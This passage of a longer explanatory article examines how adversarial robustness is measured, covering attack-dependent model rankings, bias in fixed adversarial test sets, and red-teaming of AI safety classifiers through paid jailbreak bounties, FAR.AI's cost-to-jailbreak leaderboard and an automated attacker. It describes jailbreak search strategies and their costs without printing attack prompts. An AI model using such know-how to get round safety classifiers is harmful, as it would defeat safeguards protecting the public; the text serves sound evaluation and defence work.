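| XGBoost (many trees) | can't run | can't run | 21.96% | 97.67% |

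A tester who used only gradient attacks could have mistaken the tree models' missing results for robustness. Two attacks that use only predicted labels, HopSkipJump and the older Boundary Attack, succeeded on over 90% of inputs for the tree models, except for Boundary Attack on XGBoost, which reached 87.86%. ZOO runs on every model in the table, but a tester who used it alone would rank the neural network as the most robust of the five, even though a single gradient step defeats that network.

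The two linear methods also change order between attacks. Logistic regression looks far more robust than the support vector machine under the fast gradient sign method, but slightly less robust under Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner result reflects a failure of the attack, because the fast gradient sign method found errors on 97.93% of the support vector machine's inputs within the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

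Zhang and colleagues call logistic regression the most robust of the models that have gradients, but two other attacks in their tests succeeded against it 98.44% of the time. Those attacks limited the total change across all features to 1 (an ℓ1 limit), rather than limiting the change to each feature to 0.05. For a linear model, changing the feature with the largest weight by 1 shifts the output more than changing every feature by 0.05 if that weight makes up over 5% of the total absolute weight. With 80 features, the average is 1.25%, so the largest could easily exceed 5%. The low and high success rates may both be correct, since they were measured under different limits.

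What the attacker knows can also affect the ranking. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) measured how much images must be changed to halve the accuracy of 16 ImageNet models, once with a white-box attack and once with a black-box attack that sees only labels. AlexNet, from 2012, tied for third place under the white-box attack and came last under the black-box one. The paper describes the two measures as negatively correlated, with some exceptions. But the rank correlation across all 16 models in its table is about +0.15, so it is safer to conclude that one ranking is a poor predictor of the other. The black-box ranking matters only if outsiders can't obtain or copy the model.

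### Choosing what to report

One way to deal with changing rankings is to choose a single threat model and justify it, which suits a developer who knows what attackers can do. The data limit how large the attack budget can sensibly be. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images of different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. With a budget of half that distance, an attacker can change both images into the same midpoint image, which no classifier can label correctly for both. This happens at about 9/255 for the closest pair of traffic signs, but only at 0.44 for MNIST, which is above its usual budget of 0.3.

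Testing at a single perturbation budget doesn't show how a classifier handles slightly larger perturbations, and designers may train for exactly that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curve of a model trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

Publishing the whole curve would reveal this, as well as any crossings. But the curve covers only one norm, and when two curves cross, the developer still has to decide which budgets matter before choosing a model. Summarizing the curve in one number hides this information again. Maho and colleagues' measure, for example, assumes that accuracy falls exponentially from its starting value. This assumption fitted their models well, but it allows two curves to cross at most once.

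Taking the worst case over many attacks makes the result depend less on any one of them. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the method for choosing steps, and recombined them into 576 attacks, all but eight of them new. On seven datasets, the best attack depended on the data, the threat model and whether the classifier had robust training. They therefore compared every attack with a hypothetical attack that always matches the best of the 576. Within one threat model, this worst case estimates robustness better than a single attack does, but it hides how much computation and knowledge the successful attack needed.

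Across several threat models, the worst case can let one weakness decide everything. Compare two of Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at the standard budgets:

| Model | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Lowest | Equal weights | Half the weight on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% | 9.1% | 46.6% | 51.6% |
| C8 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 49.9% | 46.3% |

C8 ranks first by a wide margin on worst-case score and by a narrow margin on unweighted average. If the ℓ∞ attack counts for half the average and the other two attacks for a quarter each, C6 ranks first. An attacker who could choose the norm separately for each image might push a model's score below the lowest of its three scores, because the three attacks may fool the model on different images.

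An average at least makes the tester's priorities explicit if the tester states the weights. But it can hide a nearly complete failure, such as C6's 9.1% under ℓ1. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard that covers nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, ranks models by two summary scores but also shows the results for each kind of attack. A developer who expects mostly ℓ1 attacks can use these separate results to apply different weights without running the attacks again.

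## Fixed sets of adversarial examples and the models they favour

Most of the comparisons so far ran an attack separately on each model. Building one set of adversarial examples and scoring every model on it takes less work. The makers of such a set build or filter it against a source model, and their choice of source can determine which of the other models scores best.

### Three ways to build a set

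The makers of a set can compute the examples, select them or have people write them. To compute them, they run an attack such as PGD on the source model and save the altered images, so every later test is a transfer attack. To select them, they collect many unaltered examples and discard those that are easy for the source model. To have them written, they ask people to invent examples, immediately show them the source model's answers and keep the examples it gets wrong.

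All three methods collect the source model's errors, so another model's score depends on how many of those errors it shares. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 examples, 50 of them in common. If the test set contains only the 100 examples that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, though the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000. If B were the source, the scores would be reversed. Suppose a third model, C, misclassifies 150 of the 1,000 examples, but only 20 of A's 100. C scores 80% on A's set, higher than B, although it makes 50% more errors than B on the full 1,000.

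A model's accuracy on a computed set, like its accuracy under any attack, is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. The bound is usually much looser for other models than for the source model. Selected and written examples have no perturbation budget, so a score on them is only the model's accuracy on a deliberately hard sample.

### How the source decides the winner

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used eight small source models to make adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested these images on 16 larger models. Half of the models in each group had ordinary training and half had adversarial training. Perturbations were limited to 16/255 under the ℓ∞ norm.

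The table shows the accuracy of two adversarially trained target models on sets of adversarial examples made with adversarially trained source models. DenseNet201 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Source model | Kind of source | DenseNet201 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
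| None (unaltered images) | – | 64.10% | 68.15% |
| DenseNet121 | convolutional | 6.85% | 21.50% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional | 7.35% | 16.80% |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutional | 8.95% | 19.60% |
| ViT-Tiny | transformer | 25.05% | 6.90% |

ViT-B/16 ranked first of the eight adversarially trained targets on all three convolutional sets and last on the transformer set. When Awad and colleagues attacked the two models in the table directly, running 20 steps of PGD on each, the models stayed within three points of each other at every budget from 1/255 to 5/255, and their order reversed at 3/255.

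The source's training matters as much as its architecture. These are the average accuracies over all pairs of source and target:

| Source models | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarial training | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Examples made on adversarially trained models worked far better against other adversarially trained models than examples made on ordinary models did. A developer who tested only with examples made on ordinary models would conclude that adversarial training raises robustness by 15 points. With examples made on adversarially trained models, the same developer would conclude that it lowers robustness by 13 points, even though direct attacks typically reduce ordinary models to about 0% accuracy.

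Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on similar features. They mapped which pixels most influenced two versions of DenseNet121 on a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version responded to the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one to feather texture and patches of background. Changes that disrupt the outline of an ostrich would plausibly fool more models than changes to its feathers. A few such maps illustrate this explanation but don't test it. The adversarially trained models were also trained to resist changes of only 2/255, an eighth of the budget used here, so the reversal might be smaller at budgets closer to 2/255.

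Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks networks by passing photographs through an optimized image filter. It reports that when the changes to the photographs were faint, a filter optimized on a VGG network was about as effective on ResNet and Inception networks as on the VGG (relative success rates of 98% and 102%). A filter optimized on the ResNet was only about half as effective on the other two (50% and 51%).

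One reason adversarial examples transfer poorly is that the search for them can overfit to the source model, exploiting details that other models do not share. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to reduce this overfitting. The attacker can randomly resize and pad the image at each step, or attack several source models at once, which takes more computation.

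The choice of starting images also matters. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, took 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly and drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000. The share of attacks that transferred differed by up to 12.5 points between the highest and lowest samples, but ordinary sampling error would produce a spread of about 12 points over that many draws if the success rate were near 50%. More usefully, the paper found that about half of the photographs were misclassified by at least one network after simple noise or a change in contrast, within the same limit as the attacks. Attacks on these fragile photographs also transferred far more often, so an attack will look stronger on a set that happens to contain many of them.

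### Filtering with 18 source models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of source-model bias. The study used each of 18 language models both as a source and as a model under test, on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI are for natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

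Each of the 18 is a base model, a network that has already learned from a large amount of text. Developers turn a base model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Phang and colleagues selected hard test examples with a modified version of an existing algorithm, AFLite:

1. Fine-tune the source model on a small part of the training data (10% for the inference datasets, 5,000 examples for the others). Use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
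2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of the training examples (50,000 for MNLI).
3. Have all 64 classifiers label every test example, and calculate the share that get it right.
4. Discard each test example that at least 75% of them (48 classifiers) get right.
5. Discard the easiest training examples by the same threshold, up to 10,000 per round for the inference datasets and 500 for the others. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when a round finds fewer easy training examples than that limit, or when too little training data remains.

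The classifiers never train on the test examples, so those examples can't influence the filter applied to them. In most cases, the first round of filtering alone removed more than half of the test examples. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of all 18 base models on the full training data and scored them on each filtered set, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

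Filtering made the test sets harder. On the full MNLI test set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest source model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Stronger source models generally produced harder sets on all four datasets. The effect was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, where most models still scored well above chance.

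The rankings changed with the source, especially on MNLI and SNLI. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the order also varied. Noise probably explains part of this variation. With the strongest sources, all the MNLI and SNLI scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If a filtered set had 1,000 examples, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about three points, which is enough to move a model past several others when 18 models score within ten points of each other.

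Nearly all models tested on sets filtered with their own base model ranked several places lower than on the full set, and none ranked higher, a pattern that noise can't explain. The few that didn't drop that far were the weakest models, which were already near the bottom and could hardly fall. The tested model and the model used for filtering were separate copies with different amounts of fine-tuning, so their shared weakness must come largely from the base model. A public set can therefore put a developer's classifier at a disadvantage even if the set's makers have never seen it, because the classifier has the same base model as the model used to filter the set.

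### Examples on which people disagree

An example can be hard for a model because its label is doubtful. Given the premise "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the claim "The man is a musician", some readers would choose entailment, while others would choose neutral because someone who isn't a musician might also play a guitar on stage.

Five people had labelled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' makers kept only examples on which at least three agreed, so the lowest possible agreement was 60%. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check what the filter had selected. In MNLI, average agreement was 88.5% on the full set, about 91% on the examples removed in the first round, and only 73.2% on the examples left by the strongest filter. The pattern was the same on SNLI.

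Stronger source models left examples on which people agreed less, so the sets that best exclude questions easy for strong models also depend most on disputed answers. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these examples were ambiguous, how many were hard enough that people made mistakes, and how many were mislabelled. They suggest collecting more votes on such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the split. If 60% of readers choose entailment and 40% neutral, a model that assigns those probabilities would score better than one that assigns 100% to either answer.

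Changing a sentence automatically can make its correct label wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in *Adversarial GLUE*. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, is an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept a sentence altered at the word level only if it fooled all three and no more than 15% of its words had changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to agree on the original label.

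Here is what happened to the sentences from five word-level attacks that had fooled a source model, averaged over the five tasks:

| Outcome | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other source models | 546 |
| Changed too many words | 259 |
| Annotators disagreed about the label | 77 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 46 |
| Kept | 72 |

Nearly two thirds of the examples that passed every automatic check were unsuitable for a test set. Of the 195 in every 1,000 that annotators checked, 46 (24%) had clearly changed label and 77 (39%) had no agreed label. Most of the discarded examples failed the automatic checks, so no annotator saw them. The breakdown therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

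In one of the surviving examples, changing a single letter in a favourable film review, from "bubble" to "bybble", turned the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Typos like this one rarely changed the label people gave the text, but attacks that substituted other words did so more often.

### Examples written to fool a model

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on two sets that people had written. ANLI is an inference dataset collected in three rounds. In the first round, the writers tried to fool a BERT-Large model. In the second and third, they tried to fool RoBERTa-Large models that had also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. AdversarialQA contains questions about paragraphs of text. It has three parts, each written to fool a different source model.

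The researchers fine-tuned their models on ordinary data only. On the first round of ANLI, about half of the models scored no better than chance, which is about a third of the answers right. On the later rounds, most did no better than chance, and the main exceptions were the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the model that the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance, which means that they had found mistakes it makes consistently. The writers had fooled a different copy of RoBERTa-Large from the one tested, which again suggests that the weakness comes from the base model.

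AdversarialQA gave similar results. Stronger source models generally led to harder questions for every model, and there were signs that the source model itself was penalised further. There is less evidence here than for filtering, because only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as sources for these sets.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, by filtering a larger collection. They downloaded photographs for 200 of the ImageNet classes and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a lynx labelled as a Persian cat, at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked clear photographs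 that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, the network filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and human selection left 80.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on it. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimated that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The photographs also fooled networks that had played no part in the filtering:

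| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50 (same design as the source) | 2.17% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% |

The low scores of AlexNet, DenseNet121 and VGG-16 show that the networks of the time shared many errors. VGG-16 is normally less accurate than ResNet-50, so its small lead here may reflect the choice of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the lead is only about 35 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues credit better architectures for the higher scores further down the table. Some of that gain may instead come from making different errors from ResNet-50. Difference alone isn't enough, since AlexNet is very different from ResNet-50 and did no better.

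Scores have risen a lot since then. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports 50.1% on ImageNet-A for CLIP ViT-B/16, a network trained to match images with captions. Larger versions of CLIP exist, so this is not the best score now possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the network's accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered its ImageNet-A score to 36.6%. The original and fine-tuned versions therefore rank in opposite orders on the two test sets.

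Neither score is a good measure of how well a model resists attacks that change pixels. Such an attack reduced the accuracy of both versions of CLIP to 0% on standard ImageNet photographs. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained to resist such attacks scored only 1.68% on ImageNet-A, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Why testers still use fixed sets

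Testing a model on a fixed set of adversarial examples takes little compute. Scoring it on 2,000 stored images takes 2,000 runs of the model, whereas AutoAttack, with up to 4,900 steps per image, could need 9.8 million steps for the same images. Anyone can repeat the test and get the same result, and it works on models that have no gradients or that the tester can only query. Masking gradients, as thermometer encoding does, gives a model no advantage, because the examples were found using another model.

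The examples are also harder for nearly every model, not just the source. This makes a fixed set useful for finding weaknesses and ruling out a poor candidate, whichever model the makers used as the source. However, a higher score does not prove that a model is more robust.

### Making the comparison fairer

A tester can address this by using several source models, but the ranking then depends on how the tester weights them. ViT-B/16 beats DenseNet201 by 16.2% to 12.1% on average over the four sets in the first table, but three of those four sources are convolutional. If the tester gives the convolutional sources together half the weight and the transformer the other half, DenseNet201 wins by 16.4% to 13.1%.

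Taking each model's lowest score avoids this choice of weights. DenseNet201 then scores 6.85% and ViT-B/16 6.90%, practically a tie, which agrees with the results of the direct attacks. An even better method counts an image as a success only if the model classifies every stored version of it correctly, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. But a model unlike all the source models will still have an advantage.

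AdvGLUE keeps only the word-level examples that fool all three of its source models, so that the set contains errors those models share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could top the ranking by making different errors from the source models. They reply that ELECTRA, which was not a source model, averaged only 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%, even though it had the highest score on ordinary GLUE. This shows that other models can also do badly, but it doesn't rule out a bias against the source models. RoBERTa, a source model, was a point ahead of T5 on ordinary GLUE (91.4% against 90.4%) but nearly seven points behind it on AdvGLUE (50.2% against 56.8%), as one would expect if the set were biased against RoBERTa.

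Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models or weighting the examples from different filters. They note that either approach would require much more computation and would still select disputed examples, since every source they tried did so. People therefore also need to check the labels. A rule like AdvGLUE's, which requires four of five people to agree, removes most doubtful labels, but it may also remove some valid examples that people find difficult.

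A set also loses value as developers learn from it. They may train on the published examples, deliberately or by accident, or choose models that happen to do well on them. To limit this, Wang and colleagues keep AdvGLUE's test examples private and have developers submit their models for scoring. Testers can also renew the set in rounds, as ANLI's makers did, using a source model trained on the earlier examples. Because both the examples and the source model change, scores from different rounds are not comparable, and the tester has to run every candidate on each new round. Using a different base model each round would also spread the source penalty over several models.

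## Human attackers and the cost of finding an error

People who write adversarial examples from scratch, as annotators did for ANLI, have no perturbation budget. They may write anything whose correct label is clear, so a tester can't measure accuracy under attack within a defined set of small changes. Given enough time, somebody will nearly always find an error. Testers therefore measure the hours, attempts or money needed to find each one.

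Different ways of measuring the effort needed to find an error can give very different results for the same search. Suppose ten people each attack a classifier for up to 40 hours and stop when they find an error. One succeeds after 10 hours, another after 30, and eight fail. The successful attackers took 20 hours on average, but the group worked 10 + 30 + 8 × 40 = 360 hours to find two errors, or 180 hours per error. The 20-hour average leaves out the failures, so it would stay the same if another 100 people tried and failed. The shortest time, 10 hours, matters most if one success is enough to do serious harm, and it can fall but not rise as more people try.

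### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used time per error to test a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character, and the team wanted it to miss almost none.

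Contractors attacked the classifier by writing stories that contained an injury but that it would score as safe. Some used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. The team trained the classifier on adversarial examples that contractors wrote unaided, machine paraphrases of those, and examples that contractors wrote with the tool. They then timed contractors attacking the versions from before and after this training. The table gives the average minutes per adversarial example, with 95% confidence intervals.

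| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool cancelled most of that gain. Contractors with the tool broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for contractors without it to break the untrained one.

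In their main comparison, the researchers assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which it was, so that all four versions got about the same number of hours of attack. They divided all the time spent on a version, including failed attempts, by the number of successes. Other contractors checked the labels and confirmed an injury in 84% of the examples.

Ordinary testing could not have shown any improvement. Among 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. It missed so few partly because the team had set it to reject anything slightly suspicious, including about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Few products could reject that many harmless inputs, but doing so did little damage here because the language model could generate another sentence, and readers liked the filtered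 stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

Time per error also does not measure how bad the errors are. One researcher rated ten examples that had fooled each version, without knowing which version was which, and found that the injuries the trained versions missed were somewhat milder or less direct. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant errors than the contractors had.

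In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a story in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

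The post also suggests why the doubling in time may have overstated the improvement. The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline cases. Many also reused a few simple tactics. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of those examples without becoming more robust to others. If so, the 26 minutes mostly measures how long contractors took to beat a classifier trained on their own earlier tactics.

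### Paid attacks on safety classifiers

Developers of language models now use classifiers to block conversations about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks in several versions of such a classifier system.

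Attackers had eight forbidden questions and tried to find one method that would work on all of them. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist items as the answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
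|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Attackers put different amounts of effort into each system, so the researchers compared rates instead of totals. The second system's rate is about half the first's, but it is based on only two discoveries. If both systems had the same true rate, the second, which received fewer queries, would still account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about 25% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

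The third system matched the second in discoveries per query, but its high-risk vulnerabilities took less time to find, 33 hours on average. Like the 20 hours in the example with ten attackers, the averages for both systems cover only successful attacks, so they exclude the time of people who found nothing. The researchers also changed the questions and the payment scheme before testing the third system, and either change could have affected how people searched.

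The final system added a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. People attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues report that it was the most robust of their systems, measured both by vulnerabilities found per query and by the least time anyone needed to find one.

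The cost of finding an error means little without the rate of false refusals, because attackers could never get past a classifier that blocked every conversation. The researchers set the first two systems in the table to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. They then ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic had described a year earlier. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

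The earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), shows why the hours of attack and the refusal rate have to come from the same system. It describes an improved version that had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic and did better than its predecessor on a sample of prompts from past attacks. But the attackers had written those prompts against the predecessor, so the sample was a fixed adversarial set with a different source model. The paper warns that the results may not be representative, because nobody had attacked the improved version directly.

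### Ranking language models by the cost of breaking them

In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks the safeguards of four language models by cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from 67 mostly public techniques, and one experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500.

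The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
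|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert's choices raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not reveal new kinds of weakness. The dollar figures are based on random search, so an attacker with the expert's knowledge would probably pay much less.

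The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries each method on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first reliable one. If a query costs 5 cents, 10% of methods pass the first test, and one method in 50 is reliable, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per method, or 875 queries in all, which cost about $44. Without the first test, the attacker would need about 103 × 50 = 5,150 queries and pay about $258.

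The researchers' full calculation also accounts for successful methods that are near-copies of each other. It gives a cost of $206 for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, or $954 without the first test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost in the same domain at $24. The dollar figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed attacker, but the researchers varied their assumptions widely and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

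### Errors in the grading

Because there were so many answers to judge, FAR.AI used another language model to grade them. The team checked the grader against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

These errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If they occurred at random, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to get a measured success rate of 75%, since 0.98 × 76.4% + 0.02 × 2.3% ≈ 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models.

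It is unlikely to be the whole reason. Ten of the expert's attacks passed the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, so the grader's errors can't be spread evenly over all answers. The services also blocked at least 80% of the unaltered biology requests before the language model saw them, which suggests that the defences in biology really were stronger.

Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the ranking, because the grader missed similar shares of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The hand-labelled sample contained no real successes against the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so nobody knows what share the grader would miss on them. This unknown share is unlikely to change the ranking, because the gap between zero universal jailbreaks and hundreds is so large.

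### What zero successes mean

If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher success rate would make that outcome even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. In general the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

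| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But if outsiders make a million attempts, a bound of 1% still allows 10,000 successes.

Two of Anthropic's tests show that attackers can succeed soon after a test in which nobody did. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes a two-month test in which nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered a $15,000 reward for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. If each person counts as one attempt, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6%.

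Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. It also reports that four teams passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a borderline universal jailbreak, and two with several separate jailbreaks. At a rate of 1.6%, about five of 339 people would succeed, so the first result was not evidence that a larger group would fail. The tests also used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

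FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 comes from the same rule. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least about 330 attacks on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues converted this kind of bound into dollars. The result depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. If they had tried twice as many attacks without success, the dollar figure would have roughly doubled. They give the same figure for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

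It is also a bound on the average cost, so some attackers will succeed for less. If success is equally likely on every attempt, an attacker who spends a tenth of the average cost has nearly a 10% chance of success. FAR.AI says in its announcement that the two models that held out resisted only the particular attacks in the test, and that this "is not a certificate of safety".

### Attackers who learn

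The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Human attackers break both assumptions. They often try many variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, all the variations fail. In the extreme case, where 300 attempts are 30 ideas copied ten times each, the tester learns no more than from 30 attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. For example, if a lock opens with one number between 1 and 1,000, someone guessing at random has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row. If the lock shows after each guess whether the number was too high or too low, the same person can open it in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time. A tester who watched only random guessers would badly underestimate an attacker who learns from each guess.

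A classifier's score can provide similar feedback. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says it gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did. FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so its bound does not cover them.

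In 569,000 queries to the third system in Anthropic's paid tests, nobody in the bounty programme found a method that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Attackers can now automate much of the learning too. In November 2026 Anthropic published results for Anvil, an automated attacker built on its Claude models. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, human testers had earlier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on a biological-safety classifier. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of 24 biological-safety tests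 and equalled them in the other. In a separate test on information leaks, Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Tests with human attackers can therefore greatly overestimate the effort needed by an attacker with a system like Anvil, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

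## From attack results to a release decision

After testing, a developer may have a list of errors, the accuracy of several models under attack, and an estimate of how long it takes to break each one. Before using these results to decide on a release, the developer needs to know which claims the results can support.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The easiest claim to support is that a model has a known weakness. One adversarial example is enough, as long as it stays within the threat model and people agree on its correct label. Testing the same kind of change on new inputs shows how common the error is. Later tests can't disprove the claim for that version of the model, but it may no longer hold after the model is repaired.

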